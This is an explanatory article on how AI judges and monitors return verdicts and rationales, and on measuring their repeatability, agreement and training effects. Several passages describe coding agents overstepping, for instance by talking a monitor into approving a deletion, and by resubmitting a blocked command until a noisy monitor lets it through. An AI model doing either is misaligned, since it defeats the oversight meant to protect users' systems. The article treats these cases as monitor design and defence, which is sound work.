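# Structured verdicts and free-text rationales from AI judges and monitors

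## Verdicts, rationales and the actions that follow from them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the checking of other language models. A developer who wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot gives better medical advice may have another model grade thousands of replies. A company that lets an AI agent run commands on its computers may have a second model check each command before it runs. A *judge* is a model that grades another model's output. A *monitor* is a model that watches another model's actions and can block them or raise an alert.

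AI judges and monitors usually return a *verdict* and a *rationale*. The verdict is a machine-readable label, choice or score. The rationale is the accompanying free-text explanation, which some papers call a critique or a justification. An *action rule* then turns this output into a block, an alert, a training reward, a place in a ranking or a decision to release a model. The rule can use the verdict, the rationale or both, and the choice matters whenever the two conflict.

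In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) trace model-based judging to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two 2023 projects that compared model verdicts on chatbot answers with human ones. Model-based judging has since become the dominant way to evaluate language models, with hundreds of documented production systems.

### A rubric grader

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with a list of criteria from physicians. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good reply contains, and negative points if it describes an error or a danger. The judge reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the judge's prompt, which asks for a JSON object (text organized into named fields) containing an `explanation` followed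 by a true/false value called `criteria_met`.

One criterion comes from Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, who adapted 79 of the conversations to Japan. It gives nine points to a reply that tells a person with acute chest pain to call 119, the Japanese emergency number. Of 54 model replies, 48 met it. The other six advised an ambulance or an emergency department but left out the number. For one of those six, a sound output would look like this:

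```json
{
  "explanation": "The reply advises an ambulance but never gives the number 119.",
  "criteria_met": false
}
```

The true/false field records whether the criterion holds, not whether the reply is good. If a negative criterion penalizes wordiness, a concise reply should get `false`. The prompt gives two worked examples of this, presumably because a judge can easily write a correct explanation and then attach the wrong value.

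Software adds up the points of every criterion marked `true` and divides by the sum of the positive points. With criteria worth 9, 5 and −8 points, a reply that meets only the nine-point criterion scores 9/14, or 0.64. One mistaken `true` on the negative criterion cuts the score to 1/14, or 0.07. The calculation does not use the `explanation` field. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompt and sum to train models. The model in training writes eight replies to each question, and their relative scores determine which kind of reply it learns to favour.

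### Rationale, reasoning trace and the judged model's own reasoning

Many current models generate a *reasoning trace*, text they write while working on a problem, before the final output. When such a model serves as the judge, the trace comes before the JSON object, and the `explanation` is a separate text that the judge presents to the reader. Hisada and colleagues tried the HealthBench prompt, in Japanese, on the same model with thinking switched off and at two levels of thinking. The prompt calls for an explanation in every case, but only the thinking configurations also produce a trace.

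Neither text is guaranteed to record how the judge reached its verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models label content under a policy that the developer supplies, and the developer can read the full trace. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that these traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy. When OpenAI evaluated the models as classifiers, it scored only the labels.

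Operators can choose not to show a judge or monitor the reasoning of the model it evaluates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Before the monitor reads a session, software removes the agent's own messages and the results of its commands, leaving only the user's messages and the commands themselves. Anthropic does this because the agent could otherwise talk the monitor into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. Withholding the agent's text protects the monitor's verdict but doesn't settle how much weight to give the monitor's own explanation.

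### Four action rules

Suppose the judge in the chest-pain case writes the explanation above, correctly noting that the number is missing, but then returns `criteria_met: true`. The action rule determines what happens to the nine points.

| Action rule | What decides | Result in the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the verdict | The value of `criteria_met` | The reply gets nine points |
| Act on a reading of the rationale | A second model or a person, after reading `explanation` | The reader sees that the number is missing and gives no points |
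| Act on the verdict, but hold the case if the rationale disagrees | Both fields, after a comparison | The case waits for review |
| Act on structured evidence | Extra fields, such as a list of missing elements | Software finds "119" on the list and gives no points |

HealthBench scoring and Anthropic's monitor both act on the verdict. The monitor's first pass produces a single yes-or-no token. If that token flags the command, a second pass reasons at length and may clear it. Once a verdict has stopped a command, the agent receives the denial along with the reason for it. The system also counts these verdicts, and after three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and turns to a human.

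Anyone who opens the log can read the rationale, but the reader's conclusion becomes a new verdict with its own error rate. Holding cases when the rationale and verdict disagree also requires a reader, but that reader only has to decide whether the two match. Zhang and colleagues gave a separate model the reply, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and had it decide whether the critique supported the verdict. They did this to measure judges, but a working system could run the same check before it acts. The check would catch the chest-pain mismatch, but not a case in which the judge overlooks the missing number in both the critique and the verdict.

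Structured evidence gives more detail than a verdict but is more constrained than free text. When Flathers and colleagues screened HealthBench for conversations about mental health, the screening model returned a label, a category from a list of 18 terms, a confidence level and a rationale of at most 15 words. Clinicians then reviewed every conversation labelled "relevant" or "borderline", without seeing the labels, so the label alone determined which conversations they reviewed. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the judge chose one to three codes from a fixed list of eight possible improvements, and a later step turned the codes into written advice. Software can count such codes as it counts verdicts, but a judge can choose the wrong code just as it can return the wrong verdict.

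### The initial case for each side

Verdicts are attractive because people can count them, set thresholds on them and test them. Flathers and colleagues had three judges from different companies grade 20 models on 610 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored replies 0.077 above the panel average and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 0.045 below it, yet all three judges ranked the models almost identically. To make that comparison from the explanations, someone would first have had to turn them into labels.

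The same holds for the consequences of errors. On 10,000 real actions, the first pass of Anthropic's monitor blocked 8.5% of harmless commands, and the full two-pass system blocked 0.4%. But in a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the full system let through 17% of dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the first pass alone. With only 52 cases, the 17% could change considerably in a larger set. Even so, an operator can use these figures to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

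One argument for rationales is that a verdict contains little information. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that a true/false reward gives a model in training one bit of information per attempt. Written feedback can locate the error, name the constraint that the attempt broke or suggest a fix. In the chest-pain case, a developer can see from `false` that the reply lost nine points but has to read the explanation to find out which number to add.

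Some evidence suggests that this extra content is useful. When Zhang and colleagues passed a judge's written feedback back to the model that had produced the reply, one revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The comparison was with the first reply, so part of the gain may come simply from a second attempt. But feedback from one of the two judges led to larger gains in every matched comparison, which suggests that the content mattered. The result supports using rationales to revise replies, but gives no direct reason to let a rationale overrule a verdict.

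Rationales also give people something to contest, but a true rationale can still omit a problem they need to fix. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of denied requests, such as applications for benefits. Fixed rules made each decision, so the verdicts were not in doubt, and a language model wrote only the explanations. In one case, a family applied for US public housing with assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact bars admission. The model's explanation truthfully cited the assets but didn't mention the home, so a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be denied again. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would similarly have led a requester who followed them to a second denial. Judges who checked only whether the stated reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations. A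 strong judge did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Rationales meant to help people fix a problem should therefore be tested for whether the fix would work, as well as for accuracy.

### Four properties that papers often run together

*Repeatability* means that a judge gives the same output when given the same input again. The usual measure is the *flip rate*, the share of items on which the verdict differs between two runs. Hisada and colleagues graded identical replies twice against 183 unchanged criteria, and 7.3% of the verdicts differed. Repeatability applies separately to rationales, since the reasons for a verdict can change while the verdict stays the same.

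*Verdict-rationale consistency* means that the rationale, read alone, supports the verdict it accompanies. The mismatched chest-pain output lacks this consistency. Some papers call this property self-consistency, but others use that term for agreement across repeated runs.

*Faithfulness* means that the rationale identifies what actually caused the verdict. Testing this requires changing the input, for example by swapping the order of two answers, and checking whether the verdict changes because of something the rationale omits. Reading the rationale more closely cannot show this.

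In practice, *correctness* means that the verdict matches a reference label from physicians, other experts or a panel of stronger models. A rationale can be right or wrong separately from the verdict, so a score can be wrong even when the rationales are sound.

A judge can have one of these properties and lack another. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose repeat runs agreed almost perfectly (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but whose choices depended heavily on the order of the answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a neutral judge would pick each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. If it explained each choice by saying the winning answer was clearer, its rationales would be consistent with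 its verdicts but unfaithful to how it reached them.

Zhang and colleagues saw a related split when they replaced the true/false field with a score from 0 to 10. Agreement across repeated calls rose in seven of eight settings, but consistency between the critique and the verdict fell in seven of eight. Accuracy fell in all four settings that used the stronger of their two judges. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three larger models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models, not people.

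### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that two raters who pass nearly everything will agree often even if neither pays attention to the items. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept its own overall pass rate but labelled independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

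Suppose two judges grade the same 100 items. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, with each judge passing five that the other fails. Raw agreement is 90%. But each judge passes 90 items in total, so by chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Expected agreement is 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If the judges had instead both passed 45 items, both failed 45, and split evenly on the other 10, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

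*Krippendorff's alpha* is based on disagreement instead. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It handles more than two raters, missing labels and ordered scales, so it suits several runs of one judge. For the 100 items above, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

Kappa can be low on lopsided data even when the judging is good. Flathers and colleagues expected most of the conversations under review to be relevant, so they reported Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and falls less when one label dominates. For the two judges above, AC1 would be 0.88. Agreement on the same 100 items can therefore look mediocre or good depending on the statistic, and a reader needs the pass rates to tell which description is fair.

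Norman and colleagues report that 85% raw agreement with human raters on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges. Chance agreement probably does not account for the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if two labels were used equally often. The raw figure excludes items that human raters called ties, which may explain part of the rest.

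In the Japanese health study, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, well below the imaginary judges' 90%, yet their kappa was higher, at 0.51. The main grader's kappa against the physicians' reference labels was 0.70. However, those labels were the ones that remained after a review had settled the physicians' disagreements, so they were cleaner than a single physician's labels, and the grader's higher kappa does not mean that it judges better than a physician.

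## Repeated runs of the same judge

The simplest test of a judge is to give it the same input again and see whether the output changes. A language model picks each word from a range of likely ones, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so identical inputs should produce identical outputs, but in practice they often don't. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists three likely reasons. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the arithmetic rounds. Some models send a request through different parts of the network depending on what else is in the batch. Providers also spread requests over different hardware. Any of these can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Ayyagari measured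 the effect on verdicts but did not test the causes.

### Flip rates on single items

Ayyagari's main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other three were Claude models. All four ran at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform, which reported the same model version throughout. Ten chatbot models answered each prompt once, and the judges graded those stored answers ten times, so any change between runs came from the judging. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference model's answer and picked a winner or declared a tie.

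With ten runs, an item's flip rate is the share of the 45 run pairs that disagree. If eight runs select one answer and two select the other, 8 × 2 = 16 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 16/45, or 36%. A nine-to-one split gives 9/45, or 20%, and an even split gives 25/45, or 56%. The judge's overall flip rate is the average across all items, including the many on which all ten runs agree.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate on Arena-Hard items with mixed verdicts | Run pairs with a different top five, Arena-Hard |
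|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 34.0% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 37.8% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 39.8% | 53% |

Sonnet 4.5 flipped about 40 times as often as Haiku on both benchmarks. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of Arena-Hard items. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which gives the overall rate of 5%. The disagreement rate on inconsistent items is similar for all four judges, although Haiku's is based on only about 19 items out of 5,000. The judges differ mainly in how many items they are inconsistent on.

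Ayyagari treats the items with mixed verdicts as close calls but notes that an unclear prompt could have the same effect. Results from MT-Bench, where the judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, support that caveat. The second question in each MT-Bench conversation often refers back to the first, but the judges received it without the first. When Gemini's scores were used to compare two models, the higher-scoring model changed between runs in 5.4% of comparisons for first questions and 7.5% for second questions.

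Part of the 40-fold spread may come from response caching rather than the models. Providers sometimes store the response to a request and return it when the same request is repeated. Ayyagari did not prevent this, so the true flip rates could be higher, and caching could explain part of Haiku's consistency. Norman and colleagues turned response caching off, and Haiku 4.5 did not stand out in their tests. Its Krippendorff's alpha across repeat runs on MT-Bench was 0.935, slightly below Sonnet 4.6's 0.946. They used different answer pairs, so the comparison does not prove that caching was responsible, but it suggests that operators should measure a judge's consistency on the service and items they will use it with.

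### Why the rankings mostly held

Gemini's inconsistency on single items barely affected its rankings. The best model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs, and no model beat the reference in one run and lost to it in another.

A short calculation shows why. If a judge prefers one answer with probability *p* on each run, and ties are ignored, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is twice the variance of a single verdict, *p*(1 − *p*), so Gemini's flip rate of 4.94% on Arena-Hard implies an average variance of about 0.025 per verdict. Averaging over 500 prompts divides the variance by 500, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.007. A model's win rate therefore typically moves by about 0.7 percentage points from one run to the next, too little to reorder models several points apart.

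Models with closer win rates do change places between runs. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Gemini reversed their order in four of ten runs. The same calculation predicts a reversal in a little over a third of runs.

The noisier judges' rankings changed more between runs. Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all run pairs on Arena-Hard. Even Haiku's top five often changed, because two models were almost tied for fifth place and a few flipped verdicts could swap them. A ranking's stability therefore depends on the gaps between the models as well as on the judge. First place never changed under any of the four judges.

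For a leaderboard, the choice of prompts matters more than the judge's inconsistency. Ayyagari repeatedly drew new sets of prompts at random from the existing ones, took one judge run for each prompt and recomputed the ranking. With Gemini on Arena-Hard, the resulting rankings did not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models. Averaging the ten runs, which imitates a perfectly repeatable judge, still left six pairs not reliably separated. When the prompts were fixed and only the runs varied, there were three such pairs. Adding prompts would usually improve a ranking's precision more than adding runs.

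### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can give the same verdict on repeated runs but change its explanation. Shergadwala (2026) tested this in *The Stability Trap* with two invented workplace applications, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes career statements. Four models produced 320 texts, and the same four models then judged every text up to 90 times at temperature 0. For each criterion, the judge returned a short justification and a "Yes" or "No". Some criteria were factual, such as a word limit, and others were subjective, such as a motivational tone.

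Verdicts agreed between runs more than 99% of the time on average, for both kinds of criterion. To find out whether the reasons agreed as well, Shergadwala measured rationale stability in four steps:

1. Software extracts the core of each justification. Depending on the criterion, this is a number, a quoted phrase or the claim itself with filler words removed.
2. A small language model turns each extract into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
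3. A clustering algorithm groups extracts whose embeddings nearly coincide.
4. The size of the largest group, divided by the number of runs, is the rationale stability for that text and criterion.

Suppose ten runs all find that a review is within its word limit. Four put the length at 185 words, three at 192, and the other three each give a different number. Verdict agreement is 100%, but rationale stability is 40%.

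| Criterion | What the software extracts | Rationale stability |
|---|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | Number | 19% |
| The career statement keeps to its word limit | Number | 30% |
| The career statement feels action-oriented | Claim | 35% |
| The review avoids absolute terms such as "always" | Claim | 47% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | Claim | 83% |
| The career statement names at least two listed skills | Quote | 92% |
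| The growth section opens with the required phrase | Quote | 99% |

Rationales were most stable when the evidence was a specific phrase the judge could copy from the text, and least stable when the judge had to count words. Language models count words badly because they process text in fragments that do not line up with words.

The 99% verdict agreement is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. On one criterion, runs agreed 99.8% of the time, but nearly all the verdicts were the same, and a multi-rater version of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52. Runs of the smallest judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, agreed only 88.6% of the time on a criterion that combined two requirements.

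### Whether the clustering is too strict

The clustering algorithm groups two extracts directly only if the cosine distance between their embeddings is at most 0.05, where zero means the embeddings point in the same direction. Shergadwala chose this strict limit to keep "155" and "156" apart, but it also applied to quotes and claims.

The strictness is useful for word counts because a text has only one correct count, so at most one group of runs can be right. If the largest group holds 19% of runs on average, at least 81% of the counts are wrong, assuming the software extracted them correctly. A rule that relied on the word count in the rationale would therefore usually act on a wrong number.

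The verdicts may still have been right. Counts of 185 and 192 both put a text under 200 words, and a reader could fairly say that the two rationales give the same reason. The faulty counting matters when a text is close to its limit. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code, which counts words exactly.

For claims about tone, the limit probably exaggerates the instability. Two sentences can express the same reason in different words and still be more than 0.05 apart. The paper gives results for only this limit and does not compare the groups with those that human readers would form. Some of the variation is also harmless. If the text contains both "transform" and "lead", one run might cite "transform" as an action-oriented word and another might cite "lead", and both rationales would be correct.

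Stability figures based on different numbers of runs are also not comparable, because they can rise or fall as runs are added. The algorithm builds groups by linking neighbours, so two dissimilar extracts can end up together if others lie between them. More runs supply more of these links, which may be why stability on a criterion about valid JSON rose from 69% with five runs to 88% with 90. On the 200-word limit, it fell from 33% to 19%. Small samples make rationales look more stable than they are, because even if five runs give five different numbers, each number has a 20% share.

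The gap between quoted phrases and word counts is too wide for these problems to explain. The 35% to 83% for claims about tone and style is weaker evidence, because it is unclear how much of the variation is only in wording. Asking people to sort a sample of the justifications by meaning would help show how much.

### Why other studies report different figures

Judges looked much less reliable in two further studies. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three openly available models three times each. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two small OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 pairs of answers.

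| Study | Temperature | Runs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | 0 | 10 | Share of run pairs that disagree | 0.13% to 9.71% |
| Shergadwala | 0 | Up to 90 | Agreement between runs | Above 99% |
| Norman and colleagues | 0 | 3 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha, MT-Bench | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | 0.6 | 3 | Krippendorff's alpha, MT-Bench | 0.27 to 0.56 |
| Yagubyan | 1 | 50 | Share of runs outside the majority | 13.6% on average |

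Temperature is one obvious difference between the two studies. Norman and colleagues removed deliberate randomness when they ran judges on MT-Bench, while Haldar and Hockenmaier used the same benchmark but kept each model's recommended temperature. Qwen 3 32B, the most repeatable judge in *Rating Roulette*, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of items. Temperature may not explain the whole gap, because the studies also used different judges and selected items differently. In addition, Norman and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of models that normally think before answering, while Haldar and Hockenmaier included such models without testing how their reasoning affected reliability.

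Flip rates also depend on which items are judged. Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs in which both answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Even so, the judges were consistent on most pairs, with median flip rates of 4% and 6%. The averages were higher because eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20% for each judge. In Ayyagari's pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, which compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with the weaker Flash-Lite, Haiku's flip rate was 2.9%. That was about 20 times its rate in the main Arena-Hard test, where the opponent was an older GPT-4. The pilot also used a different output format, so the change of models may not be the only cause.

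"Flip rate" also has more than one definition. Yagubyan counts the share of runs outside the majority, so an item judged 8 to 2 scores 20% rather than Ayyagari's 36%. Yagubyan's figures would be even higher under Ayyagari's definition. One pair reached 56%, meaning the most common verdict had 44% of the runs. This is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so any effect of order counts as inconsistency. Ayyagari always showed the reference answer first.

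Software errors in reading verdicts and provider updates to the model between runs can also be mistaken for judge noise. A flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature, the number of runs, the kind of items and the formula used to calculate it. None of these studies tested a judge released after March 2026, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

### Decisions about one item

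Inconsistency does the most damage when a single verdict triggers an action. A few flipped verdicts barely change an average over 500 prompts, but a person whose application a judge has rejected, or an agent whose command a monitor has blocked, gets only one result. One flip can also sharply change the score of an individual reply, as in the HealthBench example above, where a changed verdict on a negative criterion lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.07.

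Inconsistent verdicts are a bigger problem when an agent can retry. Suppose a monitor should block a command but lets it through in two runs out of ten. If an agent can submit the command five times, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. An operator can avoid this by storing the first verdict and applying it to every identical request.

Another remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on SummaC, a benchmark for judging whether a summary is consistent with its source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

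| Judge | One run, average | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting helped all three judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling hurts accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the drops were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between single runs.

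Majority voting helps least on the items where a judge's verdict varies most between runs. If a judge reaches its usual verdict on an item in 80% of runs, a vote of three returns that verdict 90% of the time and a vote of eleven 99% of the time. If it reaches its usual verdict in only 60% of runs, those rates fall to 65% and 75%. In Yagubyan's data, a vote needed 11 runs on average to match the majority of all 50 runs with 95% probability, and 15 runs on the most variable pairs. Running a monitor that many times on every command would multiply the cost and probably add delay.

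A cheaper approach is to run the judge a few times and send cases to a person when the verdicts differ. This catches many close calls, but agreement across a few runs is weak evidence of stability. Ayyagari calculates that after five unanimous runs, the true rate of the opposite verdict could still be as high as about 45%.

Voting also doesn't determine which rationale to use. Eleven runs produce one majority verdict and up to eleven different explanations. Shergadwala's results suggest that, for some criteria, an operator's choice of which explanation to show the user would be close to arbitrary.

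### Repeatable verdicts that are wrong

Repeated runs cannot show whether a judge is correct. The clearest case is Qwen 3 8B, the judge that favoured one answer position in Norman and colleagues' tests. On MT-Bench, its repeat runs had an alpha of 0.992, the highest of the 17 judges in that test. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, its verdict changed on 18.9% of the pairs. The answers were the same, so their quality cannot explain the change.

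The problem was worse on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items where one answer is objectively correct. Qwen 3 8B remained highly repeatable, with an alpha of 0.979, but its verdict changed with the order of the answers on 36.7% of items. On each of those items, at least one of the two verdicts must have been wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same alpha, 0.978, but changed its verdict on only 2% of items. The repeat runs alone would give no reason to prefer one judge over the other.

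More runs in the same order would not expose a judge's bias toward one position, and a majority vote would repeat the bias. Ayyagari's main test could not detect it, because the reference answer always came first. In the pilot, swapping the order did not change which model won overall, but one of the two models was clearly stronger. An order effect would be more likely to show on close pairs, which the pilot did not test.

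The same caution applies to Yagubyan's estimate of 11 runs. It describes how quickly a vote settles on the judge's own long-run preference, which may be wrong. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared their votes with human labels, and their best judge still misjudged about a fifth of the summaries after voting, averaged over the consistent and inconsistent ones.

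## Experiments on asking for a rationale

Asking a judge for a rationale can change its verdict. Researchers measure this effect by keeping the judged items fixed and varying what the judge has to write.

A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on everything before it, so a rationale written before the verdict influences it, for better or worse. In the chest-pain case, a judge that has just written that the reply never gives the number 119 will probably continue with `false`. If the judge instead misreads the reply and writes that the emergency advice is complete, it will probably continue with `true`.

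A rationale written after the verdict cannot change it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked four small judges to name the better of two answers with a single character, but let them keep writing. In up to 5.5% of the checked pairs, depending on the judge, the output opened with one answer and then argued for the other. In those cases, software that reads only the first character would act on a verdict that the judge's argument contradicts.

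Asking for a rationale can affect the verdict even when the verdict comes first, because the judge processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. Researchers can test for this effect by comparing verdict-only output with verdict-first output. To test whether writing the rationale before the verdict has an effect, they can compare verdict-first output with rationale-first output.

### The order of verdict and rationale

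Zhang and colleagues tested prompts that put the rationale before the verdict, put it after, or left it out. They started from the HealthBench prompt, which puts the rationale before a true/false verdict. Their judges were Qwen2.5 3B and the larger gpt-oss-20b. Each judge supplied the rewards for training two small models, once in medicine and once in science, for a total of eight configurations. The researchers also saved replies from the training runs as a fixed set so they could measure the judgments directly.

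On these fixed replies, putting the verdict first was the most accurate of the three formats in five of the eight configurations. It also made the judges more generous, so they missed fewer criteria that deserved credit but gave more credit in error. Verdict-only output was the most repeatable.

In seven of eight configurations, rationales supported their verdicts more often when the verdict came first. This doesn't necessarily mean the rationales were better, because a judge that has already written `false` tends to continue with reasons for `false`. The rationale may match the verdict without describing how the judge reached it.

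Each trained model then took two tests, for 16 results in total. Putting the verdict first gave the best average score in 12 of them, including two ties. The table shows how the scores changed, on a 100-point scale, when the judge stopped writing the rationale first.

| Judge used in training | Results in which verdict first was best | Average change with verdict first | Average change with verdict only |
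|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8 of 8 (one tie) | +1.8 points | +0.8 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 8 (one tie) | +0.05 points | −0.2 points |

Nearly all the benefit of putting the verdict first came with the smaller judge, and more than half of that came from a single configuration. Verdict first beat rationale first by more than either format's run-to-run standard deviation in only six of the 16 results. In another experiment, with 7-billion-parameter models, verdict first scored less than a point higher on three of four tests and 3.5 points lower on the fourth.

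Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write inaccurate critiques that then anchor its verdicts. The averages partly fit this explanation, since dropping the rationale altogether recovered 0.8 of the 1.8 points. The other 1.0 point must come from the different prompt or from chance, because a rationale written after the verdict cannot affect that verdict.

These results also depend heavily on one model, gpt-oss-120b, which graded the trained models, checked whether rationales supported verdicts, and was one of the three models used to produce the reference labels. Any bias it has could affect all of these measures.

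Other comparisons of the two orders gave conflicting results. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge graded hundreds of thousands of texts. Its scores agreed more closely with human annotations when the score came before the explanation. Putting the score first also cut the output from about 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per judgment to 10. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), however, Llama 3.1 8B checked facts slightly more accurately when the justification came first (72.5% against 69.7%).

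The fact-checking experiment also included LLaDA, a model that can fill in the words of its output in any order. Even when the prompt put the justification first, LLaDA settled the verdict within its first few steps and completed the justification afterward. So a rationale that appears before the verdict in the finished text may not have shaped that verdict, at least for this type of model.

### True/false verdicts and 0–10 scores

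When Zhang and colleagues replaced true/false verdicts with 0–10 scores, gpt-oss-20b became less accurate, but training on its scores produced better models in seven of eight results.

Tied rewards may explain this. Training favours replies with rewards above the average for their group of eight. It reinforces replies with equal rewards equally, even if one is better. The true/false rewards below are an example from Zhang and colleagues, and the 0–10 rewards are invented for comparison. Both sets average 0.675.

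| Replies | Reward from true/false verdicts | Difference from average | Reward from 0–10 scores | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | +0.125 | 0.9 | +0.225 |
| C and D | 0.8 | +0.125 | 0.8 | +0.125 |
| E and F | 0.8 | +0.125 | 0.7 | +0.025 |
| G | 0.6 | −0.075 | 0.6 | −0.075 |
| H | 0 | −0.675 | 0 | −0.675 |

Eight replies form 28 pairs. With true/false verdicts, six of the replies get the same reward, so 15 pairs (54%) are tied. With 0–10 scores, only three pairs (11%) are tied, and training can favour replies A and B over replies E and F.

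The scores do not have to be accurate for this to work. If the judge scored every reply 0.1 too high, its accuracy would fall, but each score's difference from the average would stay the same. Training depends on the judge ranking the replies correctly, which accuracy against a reference label does not measure.

The model learns nothing from a group of eight replies if they all receive the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and each reply independently earns 1 with probability *p*. The chance that all eight rewards match is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸, which is under 1% when *p* is 0.5 but 43% when *p* is 0.9. Very easy and very hard questions therefore produce the most groups with no training signal. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that in 18% of groups of eight, every reply received a binary reward of zero.

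A finer scale helps only if the judge gives different replies different scores. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a short proof that when a judge gives every reply in a group the same score, the score adds no information about which reply is better. A judge that gives nearly every reply an 8 distinguishes between them little better than one that marks them all `true`.

One of Zhang and colleagues' results also suggests that ties are only part of the explanation. When gpt-oss-20b gave verdicts without rationales in one medical configuration, 69% of pairs were tied and 39% of groups had identical rewards, compared with 35% and 6% when it gave the rationale first. Yet the trained models scored almost the same on both medical tests. The tie counts cover only the first 80 steps of one training run, so later steps may have differed.

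The two prompts also differ in order: the true/false prompt lists the explanation first, while the 0–10 prompt lists the score first. It is therefore fairer to compare 0–10 scoring with the verdict-first version of true/false grading. In that comparison, training with 0–10 scores from the 3B judge produced worse models in all eight results, by 1.5 points on average. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, 0–10 scores produced better models in seven of eight, by 1.1 points on average. The finer scale seems to help only when the judge can use it well.

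In measuring repeatability, Zhang and colleagues count a change from 7 to 8 as 90% agreement, but a change from `true` to `false` as no agreement. This could account for some of the higher repeatability of 0–10 scores.

### Scores read from token probabilities

A developer can also get a finer score without changing the verdict format. Just before a judge writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can read the probabilities of the two verdicts and calculate

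P(yes) = q(yes) / (q(yes) + q(no))

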